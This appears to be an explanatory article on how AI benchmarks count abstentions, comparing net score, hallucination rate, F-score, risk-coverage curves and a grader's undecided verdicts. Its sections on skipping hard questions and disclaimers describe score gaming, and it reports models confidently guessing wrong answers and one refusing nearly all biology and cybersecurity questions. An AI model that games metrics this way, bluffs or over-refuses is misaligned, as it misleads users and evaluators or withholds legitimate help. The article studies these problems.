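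The method lowered accuracy but raised net score for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Accuracy and net score together also reveal how often each model was wrong and how often it abstained. If $c$ is the share of correct answers, $w$ the share of wrong ones and $a$ the share of abstentions, the net score is $n = c - w$. Therefore

$$w = c - n \qquad\qquad a = 1 - c - w$$

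For Gemini 3 Pro without the method, $w$ is $0.71 - 0.43 = 0.28$, so it was wrong 28% of the time and abstained 1% of the time. With the method, it was wrong 9% of the time and abstained 30% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for each model. The published scores are rounded, so these figures could be off by a percentage point or two.

| Model | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
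| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

This works because both scores come from the same set of answers. It wouldn't work for the two open-rubric columns, which come from separate runs with different prompts.

With the method, Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell by 10 points and its wrong answers by 19. That is a net gain if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer. For the other three models, the break-even penalty was even lower, between about 0.2 and 0.4 of that credit.

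With open rubrics, the method helped at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is 0, so for that case the researchers changed the last step and had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points there comes from the second attempt, not from abstention. The method also uses more computation than a single answer, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

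Without the method, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy just from being told never to abstain. GPT-5's lead over it shrank from 12 points to 4, so about two thirds of the apparent lead came from differences in how readily the two models guessed.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, even though the prompt included the scoring rule. They would have done better by abstaining on every question.

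### What the proof leaves open

The proof is about a test-taker that maximizes its expected score. It is correct, but it doesn't establish that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist. For that to be true, developers would have to choose training methods partly by accuracy, and those choices would have to make models guess more than they otherwise would. The SimpleQA experiment found that scoring by accuracy would count against one useful method, but it didn't show that any developer had rejected such a method for that reason.

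There is better evidence that rewards during training have this effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned a reward. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They kept the 1 for a correct answer but gave 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for an error, so $\lambda$ plays the same role as $L$.

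On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a model trained with no penalty for wrong answers almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. On difficult competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, and the model still got 87.6% of the problems right. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. Too high a penalty made the model useless, as when the puzzle model abstained on everything at a penalty of 20.

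These experiments changed the training reward directly, whereas a leaderboard can influence it only through developers' decisions. Some facts suggest this influence is limited. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains often and has lower accuracy on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and this happened while most major benchmarks still gave abstentions no credit. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a source for the net score, so at least one developer was already reporting a measure that penalises errors.

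Scoring by accuracy probably slows the adoption of models that abstain, but nobody in this work has measured by how much. A fairly direct test would be for a prominent leaderboard to start penalising errors. If the models submitted afterwards abstained more on questions they would have got wrong, that would support the causal claim.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Open rubrics can reward good judgement only if models can adjust to the stated rule. The evidence so far that they can is mixed for leading models and poor for small ones.

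Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error and could abstain. The questions came from GSM8K, the medical test MedQA and the science test GPQA. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made little difference. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time would average −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for never answering.

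The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better. They abstained more at higher thresholds in all cases but one, though not enough to avoid negative scores at the two highest penalties. The difference may reflect progress between the two sets of models. It may also reflect the questions, since SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems that a model can work out.

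A rise in abstention can also be misleading. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. With a scoring rule like the one in the SimpleQA experiment and a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

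The apparent success did not hold when the threshold changed. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the number.

One possible explanation is that the models lacked an estimate of how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold for answering exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on a smaller version of this test. But when it had to decide whether to give its own answers without being told the probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9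 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Training on stated thresholds helps somewhat. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt gave. It adjusted in the right direction, but too little, and didn't match models trained for one penalty each. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence made it answer nearly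 everything.

None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may follow such rules better. Despite these failures, open rubrics are useful for measurement, because a model that ignores the penalty gets a bad score, as it should. But a hospital can't make a model careful just by writing a high penalty into the prompt. It would need to try several thresholds and check that the model's decisions change.

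### Objections

People who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model could learn to obey stated thresholds perfectly and still bluff whenever the prompt doesn't mention one, so evaluators of general chat also need to test without a stated rule. Kalai and colleagues accept that such tests are closer to real use. They suggest that these tests could score each error by how much harm it would do in context, which would measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, although agreeing on the harms would be difficult. Open rubrics are relevant to specialised products because a company can state a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything.

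Another complaint is that correct, wrong and abstained are too few categories. A model can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant, or say that it is only guessing. Errors also differ in size, and a biography with one wrong date is much better than one that is wrong throughout. Kalai and colleagues agree, and call their own scheme a "false trichotomy", but they defend it as better than having only two categories. That defence seems right for short factual questions, where most responses fit one of the three. It is much weaker for long answers, where the evaluator would have to grade each claim separately.

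Better search tools reduce the number of questions on which a model has an incentive to guess, so the effect on its total score should shrink as search improves. But the incentive won't disappear. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions can't be answered by any model. Search can also fail, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess.

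The objection that seems hardest to rebut is that people may prefer models that always answer. Mohamadi and colleagues note that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful. Developers would then have a reason to make models guess even if every benchmark penalised errors.

However, people who rate answers often can't tell which ones are false. They may give a high rating to a confident, invented answer that would have annoyed them if they had known it was false. A fairer test of what people want would show them how often each model is right, wrong or abstains before they choose. A user who preferred o4-mini to GPT-5-mini, for example, would be accepting about twelve extra false answers for each extra correct one.

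## How to count a model's abstentions

Model B abstained on 40 of its 100 questions, and an evaluator has to decide how to count them. Most evaluators count an abstention as an error, drop it from the denominator, or give it zero points and subtract points for errors. Others plot the results at every level of caution instead of choosing one rule.

### The same answers under different rules

The table scores Model A (50 right, 50 wrong) and Model B (46 right, 14 wrong) alongside a model that never answers.

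| Treatment of abstentions | Score | Model A | Model B | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an error | Accuracy | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| Left out of the denominator | Accuracy on answered questions | 50% | 77% | Undefined |
| Zero, and an error costs 1 point | Net score | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Zero, and an error costs 9 points | Penalised score | −4.00 | −0.80 | 0 |

The two models might know the same things. If Model B guessed on the 40 questions it left unanswered and got 4 right and 36 wrong, it would finish with 50 right and 50 wrong, just like Model A. The 4 extra correct answers would exactly offset the 36 extra errors at a penalty of one ninth per error, so the two models tie at that penalty and Model B leads at any higher one.

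Model A's score drops below zero when the penalty for an error exceeds 1 point, and Model B's when it exceeds about 3.3 points (46 divided by 14). At a penalty of 9 points, a user would do better with a model that never answers, since it would score zero.

Counting abstentions as errors makes sense if the user always needs an answer, or if the evaluator only wants to know how many facts a model can produce. It is harder to defend when a model declines for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests on safety grounds, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer them instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, using Opus 4.8 as the fallback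 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The blended score is the relevant one for customers who will have the fallback switched on, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

When abstentions are left out of the denominator, accuracy measures how far a user can trust the answers the model does give. On Google's FACTS benchmark, GPT-5 got 55.7% of all questions right and 64.3% of those it attempted, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a coverage of about 87%, which fits the reported 13% of questions that GPT-5 declined. It must therefore have got about 31% of all questions wrong. A reader needs both figures to work this out, because a model that answered nearly every question and one that answered hardly any could both score 64.3% on those they attempted.

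### Chow's reject rule

Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful cases comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which is about recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, $d$ for an abstention and 0 for a correct answer. The model should abstain when the probability $p$ that its best guess is right is below $1-d$. If $d = 1/(1+L)$, this threshold equals $L/(1+L)$, the threshold for a benchmark that deducts $L$ points for an error.

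For a given number of rejections, a model makes the fewest errors on average by rejecting the items it is least likely to get right. Suppose a model answers an item it has a 55% chance of getting right and rejects one where its chance is 80%. Swapping the two leaves the number of rejections unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.25. The model can keep making such swaps until it is at least as likely to be right on every item it answers as on any item it rejects.

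Chow also found how many errors each extra rejection prevents. If $E$ is the share of all items that end in an error and $R$ is the share rejected, then

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -d$$

This holds because the next items to be rejected are those right at the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, $d$ is 0.1, so rejecting another 100 borderline items would prevent about 10 errors and discard about 90 correct answers. That breaks even if the penalty for an error is 9 times the credit for a correct answer, and is a large net loss if the two are equal.

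The proof assumes that the machine has the true value of $p$, but a language model has at best an estimate. However, the swapping argument only requires the items to be in the right order, from safest to riskiest, and an evaluator can test that order without assuming the estimates are accurate.

### Risk–coverage curves

To test the order, the evaluator gets an answer and a confidence for every question and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The evaluator then goes down the list and calculates, at each point, the error rate among the answers so far. That error rate is the selective risk, and the share of questions reached is the coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve.

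In another invented example, Models C and D each answer ten questions. Model C gets nine right, and its only error is its second most confident answer. Model D gets five right, and its five errors are its least confident answers.

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C's risk | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
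| Model D's risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 29% | 38% | 44% | 50% |

The curves cross at 60% coverage. A hospital that could send half its questions to a doctor would prefer Model D, which makes no errors on the half where its confidence is highest, while a company that needs every question answered would prefer Model C.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which for a finite test is roughly the average of the risks:

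$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}$$

A lower area is better. Model C's is 0.19 and Model D's is 0.18, so the two look about equally good, with Model D slightly ahead even though it gets half its answers wrong. The area combines how much a model knows with how well it ranks its answers by confidence, and it depends heavily on where the errors fall in that ranking. An error in Model C's most confident answer would have added 0.29 to the area, while one in its least confident answer would have added only 0.01.

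Traub and colleagues (2024) criticise this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They divide the errors at each point by the total number of questions instead of by the number answered so far. With that change, Model C gets 0.09 and Model D gets 0.15, so Model C is clearly ahead. Both formulas are valid, but they average over levels of coverage that a particular user may never choose. For example, someone who needs at least 80% coverage can ignore most of the curve.

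The curve also leaves out the model's own decision to abstain. Model A's results give a single point, at 100% coverage and 50% risk, and Model B's give another, at 60% coverage and 23% risk. Both points could lie on the same curve, and the models would then differ only in when they abstain. To plot the rest of Model B's curve, an evaluator has to make the model answer the 40 questions it skipped. A model with an excellent curve can still guess whenever it is unsure if nobody applies a cutoff.

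### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues took a middle course with SimpleQA. They combine accuracy with accuracy on answered questions, using the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $w$ the number of wrong ones and $N$ the number of questions, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + w}$$

Model A gets 0.50 and Model B gets 0.575. A model can't get a good F-score by answering only a few easy questions, because its accuracy across all questions would be very low.

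However, the F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. One more answer adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator. That raises the score whenever $2p$ is greater than $F$, so a model should answer if

$$p > \frac{F}{2}$$

$F$ can't exceed 1, so an answer that is more likely right than wrong always raises the expected F-score, as Wei and colleagues recognised. For most models, the threshold is much lower than 50%. Model B raises its expected F-score by answering any question it has more than a 29% chance of getting right. If its chance on each of the other 40 questions were 30%, answering them all would add, on average, 12 correct answers and 28 errors. Its F-score would rise slightly, from 0.575 to 0.58, while its net score would halve, from 0.32 to 0.16.

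The F-score gives weak models the lowest threshold for guessing. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA (16.0% right and 20.8% wrong) give an F-score of about 0.23, so guessing should raise its score whenever its chance of being right is above roughly 12%. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, and its F-score fell to about 0.22. The F-score correctly favoured abstention here, but a model whose guesses were right slightly more often would have gained by guessing on more than half the test.

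As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each error. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) adopted this idea in *AA-Omniscience*, with a penalty of 1.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions using authoritative sources. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The models get no search tools. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so it's unclear how cautious a model should be.

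A grader model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the benchmark reports

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the correct one.

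Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate covers only the 46% of questions it didn't get right, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions (88% of 46%). Its net score was 13.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives Gemini an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. Many readers would take the 88% to mean that the model is nearly always wrong. But the figures don't fit that definition, because right and wrong answers would then add up to 142%.

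The name "hallucination rate" is also confusing because other benchmarks use it for different fractions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what language models know about particular entities, uses it for the share of answers that are wrong, excluding abstentions. Model B's 14 errors are 14% of all its questions, 23% of the questions it answered, and 26% of the questions it didn't get right. For Model A's 50 errors, the figures are 50%, 50% and 100%.

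The next table shows what the published accuracies and hallucination rates imply for four models. The last column is approximate because it ignores partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score | Right, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 10 | 57% |
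| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested at launch, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. When it answered, it was about as likely to be right as GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. The same pattern holds for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A low hallucination rate means that a model often abstains when it doesn't know, which is valuable if a search tool or a person can take over, but it is a poor guide to whether a given answer is correct.

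A model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more correct answers. If Model B learned the answers to 10 of the questions it used to skip, it would have 56 right, 14 wrong and 30 abstentions. It would make the same 14 errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 26% to 32% because the denominator would shrink from 54 questions to 44.

This may explain part of the apparent decline in some newer models. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate was 50%, up 14 points on Opus 4.8, while its net score rose by 7 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Both changes can be true only if its accuracy rose a lot. If Opus 4.8's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, Opus 5 gained 8 to 10 points of accuracy and its wrong answers rose by only 1 to 3 points, much less than the 14-point jump in its hallucination rate suggests.

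### What the net score leaves out

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a later version could cut the penalty to half a point.

A smaller penalty would raise the scores, but it isn't obviously a flaw that a model that always abstains would place fourth. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than it is right is worse than one that never answers. The questions were also chosen to be hard for leading models, so a negative score doesn't mean that a model would do more harm than good on everyday questions. No model came close to abstaining on every question, and the most cautious one abstained on 58% of them.

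Using a single penalty for wrong answers also hides trade-offs between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 had the same net score on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These rates imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The 1.8-point increases in correct and wrong answers cancel out at a penalty of 1. Fable 5.1 would lead by 1.8 points with no penalty, but Fable 5 would lead by about 4 points with a penalty of 3.

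Artificial Analysis replaced the original test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, and corrected or clarified others, so it warns against comparing scores across versions.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each of the three measures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

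From these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon must have got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, compared with 68% and 22% for Fable 5.1. Choosing Gemini 4 Carbon therefore means about 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer errors per hundred questions. It is the better choice if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. The models have improved a great deal since the benchmark's launch, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8.

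The company's overall Intelligence Index doesn't use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so it inherits the odd behaviour of the hallucination rate. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of them ones where it now abstains, the accuracy component would add 0.10 points to its index. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, which would subtract about 0.11 points. Its index would therefore barely change, even though it would answer more questions correctly and make no new mistakes.

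### Skipping the hard questions

Accuracy on answered questions is the easiest of these scores to game. Suppose two models take a test with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and each has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 30% chance of getting a hard one right. The model that answers everything would average 60%, while the one that skips the hard questions would average 90% despite having the same ability.

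Maximising this score would soon lead a model to stop answering almost anything. An extra answer raises the average only if its chance of being right is higher than the current average. Model B, at 77%, would therefore gain by dropping every answer it is less than 77% sure of. That would raise its average, perhaps to 90%, and it could then gain by dropping everything below 90%, and so on until it answered only the question it was most sure of.

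Developers who compare versions of a model by accuracy over answered questions will tend to pick the more evasive ones, even if they don't intend to. The hallucination rate has a similar weakness, since a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%.

The net score resists this kind of gaming because a skipped question stays in the denominator and earns nothing. Skipping helps only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right, which is when the score is meant to encourage it. Other tricks are still possible, depending on what the grader accepts as an abstention. For example, the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a question about who first proposed a well-known philosophical thought experiment. The sample response says the model does not know who it was, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the instructions mark the response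 as not attempted.

That seems fair to an honest model giving a hint. However, a model could put the same disclaimer in front of every doubtful guess and never lose a point, while its users still read many false names. A model can also avoid losing points by answering vaguely. For the coal coke question, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct and loses nothing, whereas an answer with a wrong decimal could lose a point.

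An evaluator can catch most skipping by publishing coverage next to accuracy on answered questions, or by comparing models at the same coverage. But to find out whether a model skipped questions it could have answered, the evaluator has to run the test again and forbid abstention.

### Abstaining on the wrong questions

Every question so far has had an answer that some model might know, but users also ask questions that have no good answer or leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of such cases, including questions whose answers nobody knows, questions with false premises, and mathematics problems with necessary information removed. A model that confidently gives a number for one of these mathematics problems has made a mistake, even if its arithmetic is correct.

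Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading language models and found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. This may be because such training mostly uses problems with a definite answer, so models learn to keep going until they find one. A careful system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The very low hallucination rates of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that some developers have since taught their models to abstain much more, although failing to recall a fact is different from noticing that a problem can't be solved.

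*AbstentionBench* mainly measures recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A model that abstains on everything has 100% recall, so recall should be reported with a second measure, such as precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) or the abstention rate on ordinary questions. Suppose a test has 50 unanswerable questions and 50 that a model could answer correctly. One model abstains on 45 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones, and another abstains on 45 of each. Both have 90% recall, but the first has 90% precision and the second has 50%, and most users would soon stop using the second model.

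When a question has an answer, it's harder to tell whether an abstention is justified, because that depends on what the model knows. Requiring the model to answer gives an estimate of how many skipped questions it could have got right. In the SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy when it had to answer the 33% of questions it had skipped, so it could apparently have answered about a quarter of them correctly. GPT-5-mini could have answered about 9% of its skipped questions correctly. Both rates are well below the 50% above which answering raises the net score, so neither model was too cautious on average by that standard. Opus 4.5 would have been too cautious for a user who considered an error only a fifth as bad as a correct answer was good.

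An average can still hide individual questions that a model should have answered. An average of 25% could mean that Opus 4.5 had a 25% chance of answering each skipped question correctly, or that it knew some of the answers and had no idea about the rest. Asking each question several times would help to distinguish these cases. If the model gave the same correct answer every time, it should probably not have skipped the question.

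Safety refusals need a separate count because they have little to do with whether a model knows the answer. Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. If an evaluator dropped those refusals from the denominator, the score would exclude almost all of both subjects, and a biologist reading it would not know that the model was practically useless for their work.

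## When the grader cannot decide

An undecided verdict is harder to count than a model's abstention, because the output was either right or wrong. Counting undecided verdicts as failures may make the model's score too low, and leaving them out may make it too high.

Most automatic graders return a pass or a fail every time. The grader in Rostane's SpatialBench-UC can also abstain, and the published results include how often it did so and why.

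### How SpatialBench-UC reaches a verdict

SpatialBench-UC tests whether image models position two objects correctly relative to each other. Its 200 prompts combine 50 pairs of objects with four relations (left of, right of, above and below), as in "a cat to the left of a chair". Each prompt has a counterpart with the objects swapped, so a model that always draws the cat on the left will get one of the two wrong.

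The grader combines an object detector with a geometric rule, as GenEval's does. The detector learned from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rule compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. For "A left of B", let $\delta$ be the horizontal distance between the centres as a share of the image's width, counted as positive if A is on the left. With a margin $m$ of 0.1, the verdict is

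$$\text{pass if } \delta > m \qquad \text{fail if } \delta < -m \qquad \text{undecided if } |\delta| \le m$$

The grader also returns "undecided" if the detector misses an object or finds several plausible candidates for one, or if the two boxes overlap too much. A fifth possible reason, an unstable verdict, never occurred in the final results. Each verdict has a confidence. Raising the minimum confidence lowers both the grader's error rate and its coverage, so the grader has a risk–coverage curve, as a model does.

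Rostane compared three ways of generating images with older open models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 received only the prompt. BoxDiff and GLIGEN, two methods built on Stable Diffusion, also received a box for each object showing where it should go. Each method made four images per prompt, or 800 in total. Coverage in this table is the share of images on which the grader reached a verdict.

| Method | Pass rate | Coverage | Pass rate among decided images |
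|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt only | 11.8% | 23.8% | 49.5% |
| BoxDiff | 40.4% | 42.5% | 95.0% |
| GLIGEN | 51.6% | 52.0% | 99.3% |

The grader passed 94 of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 800 images, failed 96 and couldn't judge the other 610. A benchmark that counted undecided images as failures would report only the first column, and a reader would conclude that the model gets 88% of its images wrong. Of the images the grader could judge, 49.5% passed. Objects placed at random with a clear gap between them would also be on the correct side about half the time, so the model seems to have ignored the spatial instruction.

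GLIGEN's 99.3% looks nearly perfect, but it covers only 416 images, of which 3 failed. The grader reached no verdict on the other 384.

The undecided images may not be a random selection. GLIGEN passed at least once in four tries on 78.5% of prompts, and all four times on 21.5%. If every image had the same 51.6% chance of passing, those figures would be about 95% and 7%. So the passes must cluster on certain prompts. Some prompts may be harder for GLIGEN to draw, or the detector may recognise some objects much more easily than others.

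### What the undecided images could change

The next table breaks the undecided images down by reason, as a percentage of all images. Rounding can make the totals differ slightly from the sums.

| Reason | Prompt only | BoxDiff | GLIGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object not detected | 56.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Several candidates for one object | 9.1% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Centres too close | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
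| Boxes overlap | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| All undecided | 76.3% | 57.5% | 48.0% |

If every pass and fail verdict is right, the true pass rate lies between $P$ and $P+U$, where $P$ is the published pass rate and $U$ is the share of undecided images. The lower bound assumes that every undecided image is wrong, and the upper bound assumes that every one is correct. Rostane doesn't publish these ranges, but they follow from the published figures. The last column narrows them by assuming that every undetected object is really absent and counting those images as failures.

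| Method | No assumption about undecided images | Undetected objects are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt only | 11.8–88.0% | 11.8–32.0% |
| BoxDiff | 40.4–97.9% | 40.4–52.1% |
| GLIGEN | 51.6–99.6% | 51.6–61.4% |

The ranges in the middle column overlap so much that the verdicts alone don't determine the order of the three methods. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could be the best of them, but only if its undecided images were correct far more often than GLIGEN's. If undecided images were correct at the same rate for all three methods, the published order would hold whatever that rate was. At a rate of one half, the true pass rates would be about 50% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 69% for BoxDiff and 76% for GLIGEN. BoxDiff and GLIGEN also receive the object positions, so if the rates differ, theirs are probably higher. The order is therefore believable, but the size of the gaps is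 very uncertain. GLIGEN leads Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 40 points in the published pass rates and by only 26 in this example.

An absent object should count as a failure, as the last column assumes, because a picture with no chair can't show a cat to the left of a chair. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would then certainly come last, and the ranges for BoxDiff and GLIGEN would overlap by only half a point.

However, detectors also miss objects, particularly when a generated object looks different from the photographs the detector was trained on. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO too. The 17.7-point gap between GenEval's score and the human score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image means that GenEval marked as failures at least 19% of the pictures that people accepted. Some of those mistakes concerned colours or counts, but they show that a failed check is weak evidence of a bad picture.

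Older image models do leave things out. When Kamath and colleagues had people check the individual objects, attributes and relations in pictures made for the harder GenEval 2 prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got only 33.7% of them right. Some of the undetected objects in SpatialBench-UC are probably missing from the images, and the detector probably overlooked others. If just 15% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images with an undetected object were correct, its range would reach up to the bottom of BoxDiff's. Rostane acknowledges that the benchmark partly measures how detectable the objects are.

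The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the undecided images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 labels would replace the 76-point range with an estimate whose margin of error is at most about 7.5 points. For GLIGEN, the margin would be under 5 points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a more general method. It treats human ratings as the quantity to estimate and a grader model's ratings as cheap supporting data, then combines them using statistical methods for missing data. It also explains how to calculate how many ratings of each kind an evaluator needs.

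### An audit with one annotator

Rostane collected human labels mainly to adjust the grader. One person labelled 200 images as pass, fail or undecidable, and Rostane then searched for the margin and minimum confidence that worked best on those images. Rostane calls the resulting grader "calibrated", meaning that its thresholds were tuned, not that verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

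With one annotator, nobody can tell how many labels another person would dispute. In the GenEval study, two of the three annotators outvoted the third on 14.9% of images, so an annotator chosen at random would have differed from the majority on about 5%. If that rate roughly holds here, a majority vote would overturn about 10 of Rostane's 200 labels, which is enough to affect the choice between two similar thresholds.

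Even with several annotators, an evaluation can mislead if it merges their labels and ignores the disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined comparisons between grader models and humans, including on code summaries. On outputs that people disagreed about, a grader model often looked at least as good as a human when it was compared with the pooled human label. With a fairer human baseline, humans did better on all three benchmarks in the paper.

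Another weakness is that Rostane tuned the thresholds and measured the result on the same images. Of many possible settings, the one that makes the fewest errors on 200 images usually does so partly by luck, so it should do somewhat worse on new images. The usual solution is to tune on one half of the labels and test on the other. Rostane recommends using separate data and more annotators in future work.

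The audit sample was also stratified by verdict, so the proportions of passes, fails and undecided images were set in advance. This was sensible because only 116 of the 946 decided images across the three methods were fails, and a random sample would contain few of them. But the grader's accuracy on a stratified sample isn't its accuracy on the benchmark.

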